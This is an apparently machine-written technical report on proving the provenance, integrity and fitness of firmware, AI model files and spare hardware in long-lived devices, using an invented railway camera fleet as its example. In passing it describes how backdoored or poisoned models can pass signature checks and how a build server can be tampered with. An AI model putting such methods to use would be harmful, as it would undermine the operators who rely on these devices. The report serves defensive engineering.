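# Supply-chain provenance of AI models, firmware and replacement hardware in long-lived physical systems

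## What a long-lived device contains and what can be proved about it

Supply-chain provenance is the practice of establishing where a product's components came from, who made and handled them, and whether anyone has altered them since. In equipment that runs software, the components include files as well as physical parts. Solar inverters, cars, medical scanners, industrial controllers and robots commonly stay in service for ten to thirty years. Over that time, technicians replace circuit boards and sensors, and manufacturers issue new software versions. Some of these machines now run an AI model on board, which also changes. After fifteen years, little may remain of the machine that passed its acceptance test except the housing and serial number.

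The operator of a long-lived device needs to know where each new component came from, whether it is unaltered, and whether the device still works with that component installed. These are separate questions, and people easily mistake good evidence about one for evidence about another. For example, a valid signature on a software update shows who released it but not whether it works.

### The layers of a device

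In an invented example, a railway installs 2,000 cameras beside its tracks and plans to keep them for 20 years. Each camera runs a neural network that looks for defects in the rail and alerts the maintenance depot to any it finds. The supplier trained the network with 32-bit numbers, then compressed it to 8-bit numbers to fit the camera's small processor. In year 9, the maker of the image sensor stops producing it.

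The lowest layer of such a camera is its chips, which include the image sensor, a processor, memory, and perhaps an accelerator that does the network's arithmetic. When the power comes on, the processor runs its boot code, a short program that finds and starts the firmware. Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts and controls its hardware. The runtime sits above the firmware, where it loads the AI model and carries out its calculations. The model is a file of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it outputs. All 2,000 cameras can share the same weights file, but each needs its own calibration file to correct for flaws in its lens and sensor, such as dead pixels or a slight tilt.

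*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) reports that a computer may contain tens or hundreds of microcontrollers, each with its own programmable firmware, often from different vendors. Network adapters and storage drives have such firmware, as do some fans and power supplies. In many PCs, a small controller starts before the main processor and holds it in reset until ready. Regenscheid wrote these draft guidelines for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with PCs, servers and network equipment in mind, but expected them to apply more widely. When NIST released the final guidelines in 2018, it noted that manufacturers often install firmware permanently, so a device may go its whole life without an update.

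Calibration files are what Regenscheid calls critical data, meaning settings that persist when the power is off, change how the device behaves, and must be valid for it to work properly. They are harder to protect than code because other software has legitimate reasons to change them. An intruder can use the approved interface to write values that are well formed but wrong.

Protecting one layer does not protect the next. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry is defined by a configuration file. Encrypting that file does not protect model weights that the chip loads from separate memory. A correctly working accelerator also cannot prevent tampering with the input image before it arrives or with the result after it leaves.

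### How long the equipment lasts, and how long its contents do

Railway equipment is expected to last much longer than most electronic systems. A British minister told Parliament that trains had design lives of 25 to 40 years, and signalling and power equipment 20 years or more (Hansard, 1993). The Rail Engineer trade article *Obsolescence management* gives 40 years as the norm for trains and signalling, and reports that most people now expect electronic systems to last five to ten. Factories and utilities show a similar gap. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers the computers that run physical processes, reports that deployed technology often lasts 10 to 15 years and can last more than 20, while typical office IT components last three to five. Many of these sites run operating systems that the vendor no longer patches.

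Cars have been getting older too. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counted 289 million vehicles in operation in the US. The Korean-language Herald Economy's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026) reported that their average age reached 13 years for the first time in 2026. This average covers only vehicles still in use, so it understates how long they last. Owners scrap about 4.5% of the fleet each year, which implies an average vehicle life of very roughly 20 years.

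Chips go out of production sooner, and their makers can change how long they promise to supply them. NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers that run AI models inside robots, cameras and similar machines. NVIDIA's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* once listed the industrial version of its AGX Xavier module as available through July 2031. Then the type of memory the module uses became scarce and expensive, and NVIDIA moved up the end date for several modules, according to *PCN #: CTIU-00115 / CTIU-00116*, a notice from Connect Tech, which builds the modules into its own products. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reported that Connect Tech will make its last shipments in July 2027, four years before the date NVIDIA had listed.

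The planned supply of newer modules also ends before a long-lived camera stops needing spares. Connect Tech's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* lists dates of January 2032 for most of the current Orin family and January 2036 for the T4000, but a camera that enters service in 2027 and lasts 20 years needs spares until 2047. NVIDIA promises at least eight months' notice before a last shipment, which is enough time to buy a stock of spares but probably not to design and test a new camera.

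Railways keep old equipment running in ways that complicate the record of what is installed where. Rail Engineer describes a platform-camera system on London's Northern Line that was 15 years old and nearing the end of the manufacturer's support. The contractor, Telent, proposed to keep it going for another 15. At Canary Wharf station, Telent replaced analog cameras with digital ones and added a software box so that the old control system could keep sending analog commands. It then overhauled the cameras it had removed and used them as spares along the rest of the line. These changes added software that was not part of the original design and used parts with their own service histories.

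Operators do not always keep track of such things. GHD's *Conventional Signalling and Obsolescence Management* (2023), a review for Britain's rail regulator and the infrastructure company Network Rail, examined regional teams' registers of obsolete signalling equipment. GHD counts an item as obsolete once the manufacturer no longer supplies it to the original specification. Some entries gave the quantity as "lots" or "few". The teams assessed the risk only after an item had become obsolete, when the cheaper remedies were mostly no longer available. A railway with records like these would struggle to identify which of its 2,000 cameras had the old image sensor, let alone who had handled the replacements.

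### Checking a file

Cryptography offers exact tests for files. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one digit of the file changes the string completely. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay by hardware designer Andrew Huang on bunniestudios, illustrates this with a file whose hash changes from "cat-mouse-panda-bear" to "peach-snake-pizza-cookie" when a single digit changes. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than strings, but nobody has a practical way to find them for a sound hash function. The railway can therefore compare 32-byte hashes instead of whole models.

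A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key, pk. The signer computes a signature s from the file x and the secret key. Anyone can then run Verify(pk, x, s), which returns true if the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. If even one bit of x changes, it returns false. This assumes that the secret key has stayed secret.

A public key is a number that does not by itself identify its owner, so an issuer signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a given party for a given period. The issuer's own key may need a certificate too, and so on up a chain. The chain has to end at the device's root of trust, which is the hardware, code or key that the device trusts without checking and from which all other checks start. In the camera, this might be a few hundred bytes of boot code in read-only memory, together with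 the hash of the manufacturer's public key, which the factory burns permanently into the processor.

Secure boot uses these components each time the device starts. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes the sequence for servers, and a camera can follow the same one. The hardware root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the next piece, and so on up to the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the device does not run the file and may fall back on a stored copy.

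In a machine like the camera, the runtime opens the weights as a data file after the boot sequence has finished, so secure boot covers them only if the designer added a check for them. The check also happens only at startup. If a camera runs for eight months between restarts, the last evidence about its software may be eight months old. Remote attestation, in which a device provides signed evidence about what it is running now, addresses part of this. Secure boot also depends on a hardware root of trust and on getting keys safely into every device, and Sen and Dasgupta (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that this becomes complicated across a mixed population of hardware.

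### Four claims

These tools make it possible to state exactly what someone might claim about an artifact x. An artifact is any file that a supplier releases and someone installs, such as a firmware image or a model file.

1. *Integrity*: H(x) = h, where h is a reference hash that someone recorded earlier. The file is unchanged from that reference.
2. *Authenticity*: Verify(pk, x, s) = true, for a public key pk whose owner is known. The file comes from the party it is said to come from.
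3. *Provenance*: there is a checkable record of who made x, from what, by which steps, and who has held it since.
4. *Fitness*: the device meets its requirements, in its actual installation, with x in it.

The first two are calculations that take a fraction of a second. Provenance depends on documents and can be more or less complete. Fitness needs tests on a real device against a written requirement, for example that the camera must find 95 of every 100 cracks above a certain length.

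None of the four guarantees another. Suppose an intruder takes over the supplier's download page and replaces both the model file and the hash printed beside it. The railway's engineer computes the hash, finds a match, and has established integrity relative to a worthless reference. A signature check would have caught this. But a signature check passes when a technician installs last year's firmware, which the supplier signed and whose flaws are now public. There authenticity holds, while integrity fails against the hash of the version that the railway approved. (Updates therefore carry version numbers and other signed metadata.)

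Authenticity without provenance is common. The supplier's signature on the compressed model may be valid even though nobody recorded which trained model it came from or which tool compressed it. If that tool later turns out to have a bug, the railway can't tell whether its cameras are affected. The reverse also happens. An open-source project may publish an unsigned runtime with its source code and exact build instructions. If the railway builds the runtime itself, gets a file identical to the published one bit for bit, and logs every step, it has good evidence of how the file was made.

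Fitness is the claim most often wrongly inferred from the other three. In year 10, a technician fits a substitute image sensor to one of the cameras and leaves the model unchanged. The weights still match their hash, the signature is still valid, and the records are complete. But the new sensor produces more noise in dark areas, and the network was never trained on such images, so it starts to miss hairline cracks. A simpler case is a calibration file copied from camera 412 to camera 413. The file is unaltered and properly signed, and its history is known, but it corrects for the wrong lens.

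A device can also be fit when everything else about it is in doubt. For example, a camera may pass every test after a repairer loads firmware of unknown origin. The railway then knows how the camera behaves under the conditions it tested, but very little about how it behaves under others. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant subtle degradations that appear only under specific conditions. An acceptance test would be unlikely to include those conditions by chance. They also treat the security goals for such devices as independent of one another, and note that an officially released model can still contain a backdoor. The hash of such a model matches and its signature is valid, because the file is exactly the one the supplier released.

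### Why a part cannot be hashed

The checks above work because anyone can read a file in full without damaging it. The equivalent test for an image sensor would have to establish that its circuits match the design. Huang argues in the bunniestudios essay that no "hardware hash function" exists. The best available check on a modern chip is to strip it layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it, or to image it with X-ray equipment the size of a building. He thought a non-destructive method might be possible, but estimated that a proof of concept alone would take tens of millions of dollars and a couple of years.

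Rail Engineer mentions destructive tests on stored spares as a way to find out whether the rest of the stock is still usable. That makes sense when a whole batch ages together, but it is a weak test for a few bad parts among many good ones. If 20 of 2,000 replacement sensors are bad and the railway tests 20 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one bad sensor is about 18%.

The timing of the check also matters. The railway can verify a program immediately before running it. Huang (2020), in *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use"), points out that hardware is verified far from where it is used and under someone else's administration. Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers all handle the package between the check and the use. An attacker may not need an accomplice among them. The essay describes buying a product, tampering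 with it, and returning it in its original box for the seller to pass on.

This weakness also affects the tests on files, since hardware computes the hashes. A malicious chip could report the expected value for a file that does not match it. Huang concludes that publishing a chip's design does not by itself make the chip more trustworthy, because the buyer still can't tell whether the chip follows the design. He proposes building much simpler devices from parts that people can inspect, with an FPGA in place of a fixed processor because its configuration is a file that can be checked. That may suit the secure messaging device he was designing, but it seems unlikely to work for an image sensor, where what matters is the silicon itself. For parts, then, the railway has to rely mostly on measurements of how the part behaves, and on custody records and identifying markings or keys, which counterfeiters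 try to fake.

### Who might interfere

Several parties have the opportunity to compromise the camera. The supplier controls the official release and could ship a harmful model, either deliberately or unknowingly after a break-in at its offices. A distributor can substitute parts. A repairer opens the camera and often has the tools to rewrite its firmware. A network attacker may reach it through the update channel or a flaw in old software, and Sen and Dasgupta note that firmware on such devices can go unpatched for long periods. People with physical access also have the opportunity, and a camera on a pole beside a railway line can be reached with a ladder.

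Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach: the inputs and outputs only, the device's software, a captured device, or a captured device plus a laboratory that can open up its chips. They ask that any security claim state how much time, what equipment and how many devices the attacker is assumed to have. The theft of one camera can put the other 1,999 at risk, because an image crafted to fool the stolen copy of the model will fool every camera that runs the same model. Their main scenario assumes that the model's owner and release process are trustworthy, and they treat supply-chain compromise and stolen signing keys as separate cases. Trusting the owner and release process for 20 years is a large assumption, since a supplier may change hands, lose staff or close.

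Judging from ordinary maintenance rather than measured data, most faults in such a fleet will nevertheless be accidents. Memory wears out and flips a bit, a technician picks the file for the wrong camera model, or a distributor sends a later revision of a sensor under the same part number. Regenscheid's draft covers both inadvertent and malicious unauthorized changes, and the final version, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), calls for mechanisms to prevent, detect and recover from them. A hash check catches a flipped bit as surely as a saboteur's edit. But a signature check has no basis for rejecting the wrong file or the revised sensor, because both are genuine products of their makers.

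## Bills of materials and build records: what they cover in a device

The railway can notice a wrong file or a revised sensor only if it has a list of what each camera should contain. The software industry has standard formats for such lists and for signed records of how a supplier built a file. These tools work best for programs on servers, where an engineer can often read the source code and install a new version the same day, and are harder to use for a camera on a pole beside a railway line.

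### Listing components and matching flaws

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and the relationships between them. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. A CycloneDX file for the camera's firmware might contain this entry:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
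  "name": "zlib",
  "version": "1.2.11",
  "purl": "pkg:generic/zlib@1.2.11",
  "cpe": "cpe:2.3:a:zlib:zlib:1.2.11:*:*:*:*:*:*:*"
}
```

Zlib is a compression library used in many devices. The last two lines identify it in two naming schemes, package URL and Common Platform Enumeration, so that other programs can look it up. Public databases give each known vulnerability a CVE number and list the product versions it affects, and a scanner compares those lists with the SBOM. CVE-2018-25032, for example, is a memory-corruption flaw in zlib versions before 1.2.12, so the scanner would report a match for the camera.

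A match does not show that an attacker can use the flaw. This one is in the code that compresses data, and the camera might only decompress. The supplier can declare this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which lists a product as not affected, affected, fixed, or under investigation for a particular flaw. The railway can then leave its cameras alone, provided the supplier is right. In *embedded world North America 2026 Recap*, McConnell (2026) relays a colleague's warning that one statement can't cover a whole product line, because different compiler settings change which code can run. McConnell's employer, Finite State, sells firmware analysis, but the point seems sound.

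An SBOM can also record whether a component is inside a program or in a separate file that the program loads when it runs. Both formats make this distinction (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *RelicBOM*). A technician may be able to replace zlib if the camera loads it from a separate file, but if the supplier compiled it into the main program (static linking), somebody has to rebuild the program.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), whose main obligations apply from December 2027, will make SBOMs compulsory for most products of this kind. According to *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, manufacturers will have to produce an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies and keep it up to date. They must give it to the market authorities on request, but they need not publish it. The railway may therefore have no right to see the SBOM unless its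 purchase contract grants that right.

### Recording the build

An SBOM lists what the supplier believes went into the firmware, and someone who tampers with the build can make that belief false. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recounts how, in 2020, intruders gained access to thousands of networks through an update from SolarWinds, whose software many governments and companies ran. They had planted a program on the company's build server that waited for the compiler to start and then swapped one source file for a modified copy, leaving the code in the company's repository unchanged. SolarWinds then signed the update with its own key, so customers who checked the signature saw nothing wrong.

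The open framework in-toto makes such a swap harder to hide. A project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps from source code to release and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier then checks that each step's input files match the previous step's output files.

In-toto also has a general format for signed statements about a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses it for build attestations, which are signed statements about how someone produced an artifact. For the camera's firmware, with the identifiers shortened, one might look like this:

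```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "railcam-fw-4.2.0.bin",
    "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c41d7..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {"product": "railcam", "version": "4.2.0"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "railcam-source", "digest": {"gitCommit": "51ab09e2..."}},
        {"name": "zlib-1.2.11.tar.gz", "digest": {"sha256": "c3e5e9fd..."}}
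      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "supplier-build-service"}}
  }
}
```

The record's subject is the firmware image, identified by its hash. The record also lists the source code and the zlib archive that went into the image, each with its own hash, and the service that ran the build. Under SLSA, whoever receives the file is expected to know in advance what the record should contain and to check the actual record against that. The railway might accept only firmware that the supplier's build service made from the supplier's repository. It would then reject an image that an employee had compiled on a laptop, even if the image was signed with the supplier's key.

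SLSA grades builds by how much an outsider can rely on the build record. Its *Build* page defines level 1 as having a record, which helps catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service, which guards against tampering during the build.

The SolarWinds intruders tampered with the software during the build, so a level 2 record would probably not have exposed them. The compromised server would have signed a normal-looking statement listing the clean source code and the hash of the malicious file. Level 3 would have made the swap much harder, although an intruder who controls the build service itself can still produce false records. A second build on an unconnected machine might have revealed the attack by producing a file with a different hash. That check only works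 if the same source always compiles to an identical file, and in many projects it does not.

*Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports a more recent attack closer to the customer, in which an attacker compromised the update infrastructure of cPGuard, a security product, and sent a malicious update to nearly 3,000 customer servers. Unless the attacker also controlled the vendor's build service, the malicious file could not have had a valid build attestation, but this would have stopped the update only if the customers' servers checked for one before installing it.

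All these records need signatures, and a signing key that must stay secret for 20 years is a security risk. Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore, the signer's software creates a new key pair and proves the signer's identity through an existing login, such as an email account or an automated build job. A certificate authority called Fulcio then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* documentation. The software signs the file and discards the secret key. It then records the file's hash, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log where anyone can add entries but nobody can delete them.

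By the time the railway downloads the file, the certificate has long expired, so the verifier checks that the log entry dates from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. According to Sigstore, a signer using conventional certificates has to protect a key for years and re-sign every file before the certificate expires. Somebody has to monitor the log, though, because the entry left by a thief who signs with a stolen login is useful only if someone reads it.

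### The argument that devices need more

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the tools do not fully cover a device like the camera:

1. The tools identify components by name, version or file hash.
2. Much of what determines a device's behavior has no such identity.
3. The tools assume that someone can rebuild and deploy a fix quickly.
4. They assume a verifier that is online and has current keys.
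5. They assume that a maintainer still exists.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the inventory will have gaps. Each of the other three is a reason why even a complete inventory might not lead to a repair. The conclusion is modest, since it is consistent with the tools covering a good deal, but each premise is open to challenge.

### Finding components in compiled firmware

Identifying a component by name, version or hash works when the railway receives it as a separate file. It is harder when the supplier has compiled the component into a larger program. The camera's copy of zlib, for example, may have no file of its own to hash, so somebody has to know it is there to list it.

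SBOM generators mostly find components by reading the lists that package managers keep. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, tested how much this misses. They wrote small projects in six languages, added their own components in known ways, and tested five popular generators on them in 225 runs. The generators found most of the components that a package manager had installed. None found source code that the researchers had copied into a project, or a C library that they had statically linked. This matters for cameras because most firmware components are written in C or C++.

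Firmware is also awkward to inspect. *Automated SBOM-Driven Vulnerability Triage for IoT Firmware* (2026) explains that developers save memory by removing the symbol tables that would help an analyst recognize a program. They often merge several standard tools into a single program, BusyBox, and they compress the file system in formats that need special software to unpack.

The choice of SBOM tool can determine whether a device appears to have any vulnerabilities. *UniBOM* (2025) compared tools on 258 firmware images for wireless routers from D-Link, OpenWrt and TRENDnet. After the images were unpacked, the SBOMs from Syft led to 4,582 vulnerability matches, while those from Trivy and Microsoft's sbom-tool led to none. The study did not check the matches against a known list of components, so 4,582 may be too many or too few.

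Some of these accuracy problems also occur in bills of materials for ordinary software. Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Software Dark Matter*, looked for files that are present in a product but absent from its metadata. They found 57 plugins for Jenkins, a build automation tool, that contained a different version of a library from the one declared. They also cite a comparison in which nine scanners reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that tools were moderately good at detecting packages in Python projects but generally poor at filling in the details. One of them, gh-sbom, got the version right 66.6% of the time. Some disagreements between tools come from choices that no standard settles. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that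 early versions of Trivy left out packages needed only for development, while Syft listed them.

Analysis of the compiled firmware can identify components when metadata is missing. Programs contain text that survives compilation, such as error messages, copyright notices and version banners. Older tools search this text for known products. RelicBOM, built by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to read the text and propose components, including ones that no catalogue lists. It then applies fixed rules to accept only the proposals that the file itself supports.

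The RelicBOM team tested the tool on 1,173 program files from Debian, a version of Linux, chosen because their source projects were missing from the other tools' catalogues. Four existing tools identified at most 0.3% of the projects, while RelicBOM identified 39.6%. By the team's own assessment, 78.7% of the components RelicBOM reported were correct. The test targets a gap in the older tools' coverage, and they would do much better on well-known libraries. But firmware contains many components that only one vendor uses, and public catalogues are unlikely to include them.

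Matching vulnerabilities also requires the right version. RelicBOM identified both the project and the version correctly for 186 of the 1,066 files with a known release, or about 17%. Much of the shortfall is beyond any tool that relies on text, because 198 of the 1,173 files contain no mention of their project. The researchers then ran RelicBOM on 101 proprietary firmware images from network security appliances and vehicles. It reported 193 products, including 148 that the two older tools used for comparison did not report. Two security researchers found evidence in the files for all 148. Nobody had a complete list of what the images contained, so the number of components that every tool missed is unknown.

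The method costs an estimated $4.70 for a firmware image with 1,000 program files, so the railway could check a supplier's SBOM against the firmware it receives and ask about any component that appears in only one of them. This would catch many omissions, but it wouldn't prove that the SBOM was complete.

### Weights, calibration files and sensors

The number of cracks the camera finds depends on its model weights, calibration file and image sensor. The weights and calibration file have hashes like any other file, so the claim that such components have no identity is too strong. Reichmann and colleagues note that the CycloneDX format can also describe a hardware bill of materials (HBOM), which could list the sensor by maker, part number and revision. An AI-BOM does a similar job for models and their training data. In principle, the railway could list everything in the camera.

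Whether the supplier has to list a model's weights depends on what counts as a component, and the official definitions disagree. SPDX accepts "any unit of content that can be associated with a distribution of software," which would include the weights. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, requires a component to be "a single executable file or an archive file," which would probably exclude them. Reichmann and colleagues propose counting only outside code that the product executes, arguing that exploitable flaws come from this code. That suits a search for vulnerabilities, but a calibration file from the wrong camera can make the camera miss cracks without containing any vulnerability. The CRA's definition of a component includes hardware, but the SBOM it requires covers only a product's software elements.

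Even with a complete list, a weaker form of the problem with premise 2 would remain, because the identity exists but reveals little about behavior. An SBOM normally describes a product, but each of the 2,000 cameras has a different calibration file, so the railway would need a separate record of which hash belongs to which serial number. For the sensor, an HBOM can give only what the maker or distributor declares. A vulnerability database would not list a mismatch between a noisier sensor and an old model, since each may match its own bill of materials.

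Few organizations seem ready to fill in such lists. In a survey that Plexal and GCSCC ran before a workshop, 78% of respondents reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. This is weak evidence, because only 18 people from 13 organizations answered, and they had chosen to attend a workshop on the subject.

### Waiting for the vendor to rebuild

When a library's developers fix a flaw, server operators can often install the new version directly, but the owner of a firewall or camera usually has to wait for the vendor to build the fix into new firmware. The November edition of InfraTrust, a monthly report from the firmware security company Eclypsium, tracked 373 security advisories from 23 infrastructure vendors between October 15 and November 19, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026). Of these, 38 covered flaws that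 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists as known to be exploited. In 33 of the 38, the flaws were in bundled third-party components, mainly PHP, Node.js and OpenSSH.

The 87% is a share of advisories, not of attacks. One flaw in PHP, a programming language, can lead to separate advisories from every vendor whose products contain it, so a few serious flaws could account for much of the total. The count also leaves out vendors that have published nothing, and it covers firewalls and similar network equipment, which attackers target more heavily than they would a trackside camera. Even so, the figure shows that much of device vendors' emergency patching fixes other people's code.

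The wait for a fix can last weeks, as it did with the pair of PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell. On October 26, CISA listed them as exploited. A few days later, Zorz (2026), in *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day*, reported that attackers had combined them with another flaw to take full control of firewalls. On November 20, according to ThreatRoundup, fixes were still partial or missing for affected products from seven vendors, including Siemens, Juniper and Netgear. The supplier of a nine-year-old camera might well take longer than these large companies, which have current products and active security teams.

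An SBOM is still useful despite the delay, and in one respect the delay makes it more valuable. On the day a flaw becomes public, the railway can search its SBOMs, find the affected devices and restrict access to them while it waits. ThreatRoundup similarly advises taking firewalls' management pages off the internet. This use of SBOMs answers premise 3 as a criticism of inventories, but restricting access works less well as a long-term substitute for repair, because the camera has to stay connected to send its alerts. Old flaws also persist for a long time. Reichmann and colleagues quote an official US review which expected Log4Shell, a severe flaw found in a Java logging library in 2021, to remain in some systems for "a decade or longer."

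AI is meanwhile shortening the time attackers need. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reported in November new flaws of this kind in connected devices, including those in critical infrastructure. McConnell describes a team at Finite State that used AI agents to test about 16 devices already on sale, without access to the source code. The agents demonstrated about 70 exploits by running them. An engineer on the project said an attacker could start with the same modest resources. Suppliers can use these methods too, and ThreatRoundup mentions that Fortinet's October updates fixed a batch of bugs found with AI models. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as an agent finds it, while the railway has to wait for new firmware, test it and install it on 2,000 cameras.

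### Checking signatures without a connection

Sigstore depends on a public log, but a camera that may be offline for months would not have to contact that log to check its firmware. When Fulcio issues a certificate, a separate certificate log returns a signed timestamp, which a client can verify offline, according to Sigstore. The supplier can package the signature, the certificate and the log's signed evidence with the firmware, so that everything needed for the check arrives together.

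A server at the maintenance depot could check the Sigstore signature and the build attestation for the cameras, then send them the firmware. The cameras would need only the simple signature check they already perform, so premise 4 is mostly false for a railway with a well-run depot.

Verification also depends on which keys the verifier trusts. Evertrust, a company that sells certificate management, explains that Sigstore verifiers fetch Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key through a signed channel so that the project can replace them safely. A spare camera that has spent eight years on a shelf has only the keys it was packed with. If the supplier has replaced them since, the camera may reject genuine firmware. Conventional signing keys have a similar problem when they expire. The depot's server can keep its own keys current, but it can't update a camera that no longer accepts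 anything the supplier signs.

### When the maintainer has gone

An SBOM remains useful after the supplier closes. The firmware no longer changes, so the list stays as accurate as it ever was, and the railway can keep comparing it with newly published flaws. If there is no list, analysis of the firmware can recover part of one without the supplier's help. VEX statements become less useful over time because they cover only the flaws known when the supplier wrote them, and the supplier can no longer assess whether new flaws affect the camera.

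A further reply to premise 5 is that anyone with the skill can take over an abandoned open-source library and repair it. The railway could pay a contractor to correct the zlib flaw and rebuild the firmware, if it had the rest of the source code and the build instructions. But secure boot on the cameras accepts only firmware signed with the supplier's secret key. Without that key or a way to replace it, the railway could not run the repaired firmware on its cameras.

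The Cyber Resilience Act should at least improve the records that suppliers leave behind. ENISA's survey on SBOMs at the end of 2025 received 334 responses, about 65% from organizations with more than 250 employees. About 78% had started to adopt SBOMs, but only 9% had a mature and fully automated process. Only 26% expected to fully automate SBOM updates throughout a product's support period, when the manufacturer undertakes to fix vulnerabilities. Making SBOMs highly complete was quite or extremely difficult for 62%. Large companies with an interest in the subject probably answered more often than others, so these figures may overstate the industry's progress.

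Smaller suppliers appear less prepared. ENISA surveyed small and medium-sized enterprises in February and March 2026 for its *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026), and McConnell gives the sample as 194 organizations in 31 countries. Martel Innovate's *Cyber Resilience Act for SMEs* reports that 66% had heard of the CRA, but only 13% felt confident about the technical documentation, which includes the SBOM. OpenSSF's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026), based on 843 respondents, found that awareness had stopped growing among open-source projects and the companies that depend on them.

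Buyers rarely receive the SBOMs that do exist. In ENISA's SBOM survey, 39% of respondents never received an SBOM with the off-the-shelf software they bought, 39% rarely did, and 2% always did. A railway has the most influence over this before it signs the purchase contract, when the supplier still wants the order and still employs the people who know what is in the firmware. Only 10% of the organizations in the survey required SBOMs in their supplier contracts.

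## Signing a trained model and recording where it came from

A purchase contract could also require the supplier to sign the camera's defect detector and document its training. A trained model usually arrives as a directory of files that work properly only together. The detector might look like this:

```
railcam-detector-3.1/
    weights.onnx       the 8-bit weights
    config.json        image size, alert threshold
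    labels.txt         names of the defect types
    preprocess.json    scaling of the pixel values
```

The smaller files also affect what the camera reports. If someone raises the alert threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the camera will no longer report many of the cracks it used to, even though the weights have not changed.

### Signing the whole directory

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers such a directory with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. Signing takes four steps:

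1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the directory. It can split very large files and hash the pieces separately.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, in the same in-toto format that build records use.
3. It signs the manifest and puts the manifest and signature together in an envelope.
4. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a separate file beside the model.

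Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix files from different releases. A configuration file from version 3.0 and weights from version 3.1 would each have a valid signature but might work badly together. In Red Hat's demonstration on one of IBM's Granite language models, deleting `config.json` makes verification fail even though the weights are intact.

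The signer can use a plain key pair, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a company or public authority, or one of Sigstore's short-lived certificates. Anyone can produce a valid signature with their own key, so the verifier has to state whose signature it will accept. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the standard tool, explains that this setting has no sensible default. For Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* specifies an IBM email address and IBM's own login service. The railway would need to agree on an equivalent with its supplier.

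To verify the model, the tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again, and compares the two lists. A changed, missing or extra file makes verification fail, apart from files that the user has told the tool to ignore. For the camera, this gives the following results:

| Change | Does verification catch it? |
|---|---|
| A memory fault flips one bit in `weights.onnx` | Yes |
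| A technician edits the alert threshold in `config.json` | Yes |
| A technician copies in a different `config.json` from version 3.0 | Yes |
| Someone replaces the whole directory and its signature with version 3.0 | No, because the old signature is still valid |
| A technician installs another camera's calibration file, which is stored outside the directory | No |
| A repairer fits a different image sensor | No |
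| The supplier trains the detector on bad data, then signs it | No |

The protection also depends on signing everything that affects the model's behavior. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, and demonstrated an attack through templates and metadata that the signature did not cover. Signing the full release and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack. The railway's supplier could do this for the four files above, but each camera's calibration file would need its own signature.

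*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. A signature that the supplier adds only on release day cannot show whether the model was altered earlier. The paper also recommends verifying the signature just before the device loads the model into memory.

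### Who signs models

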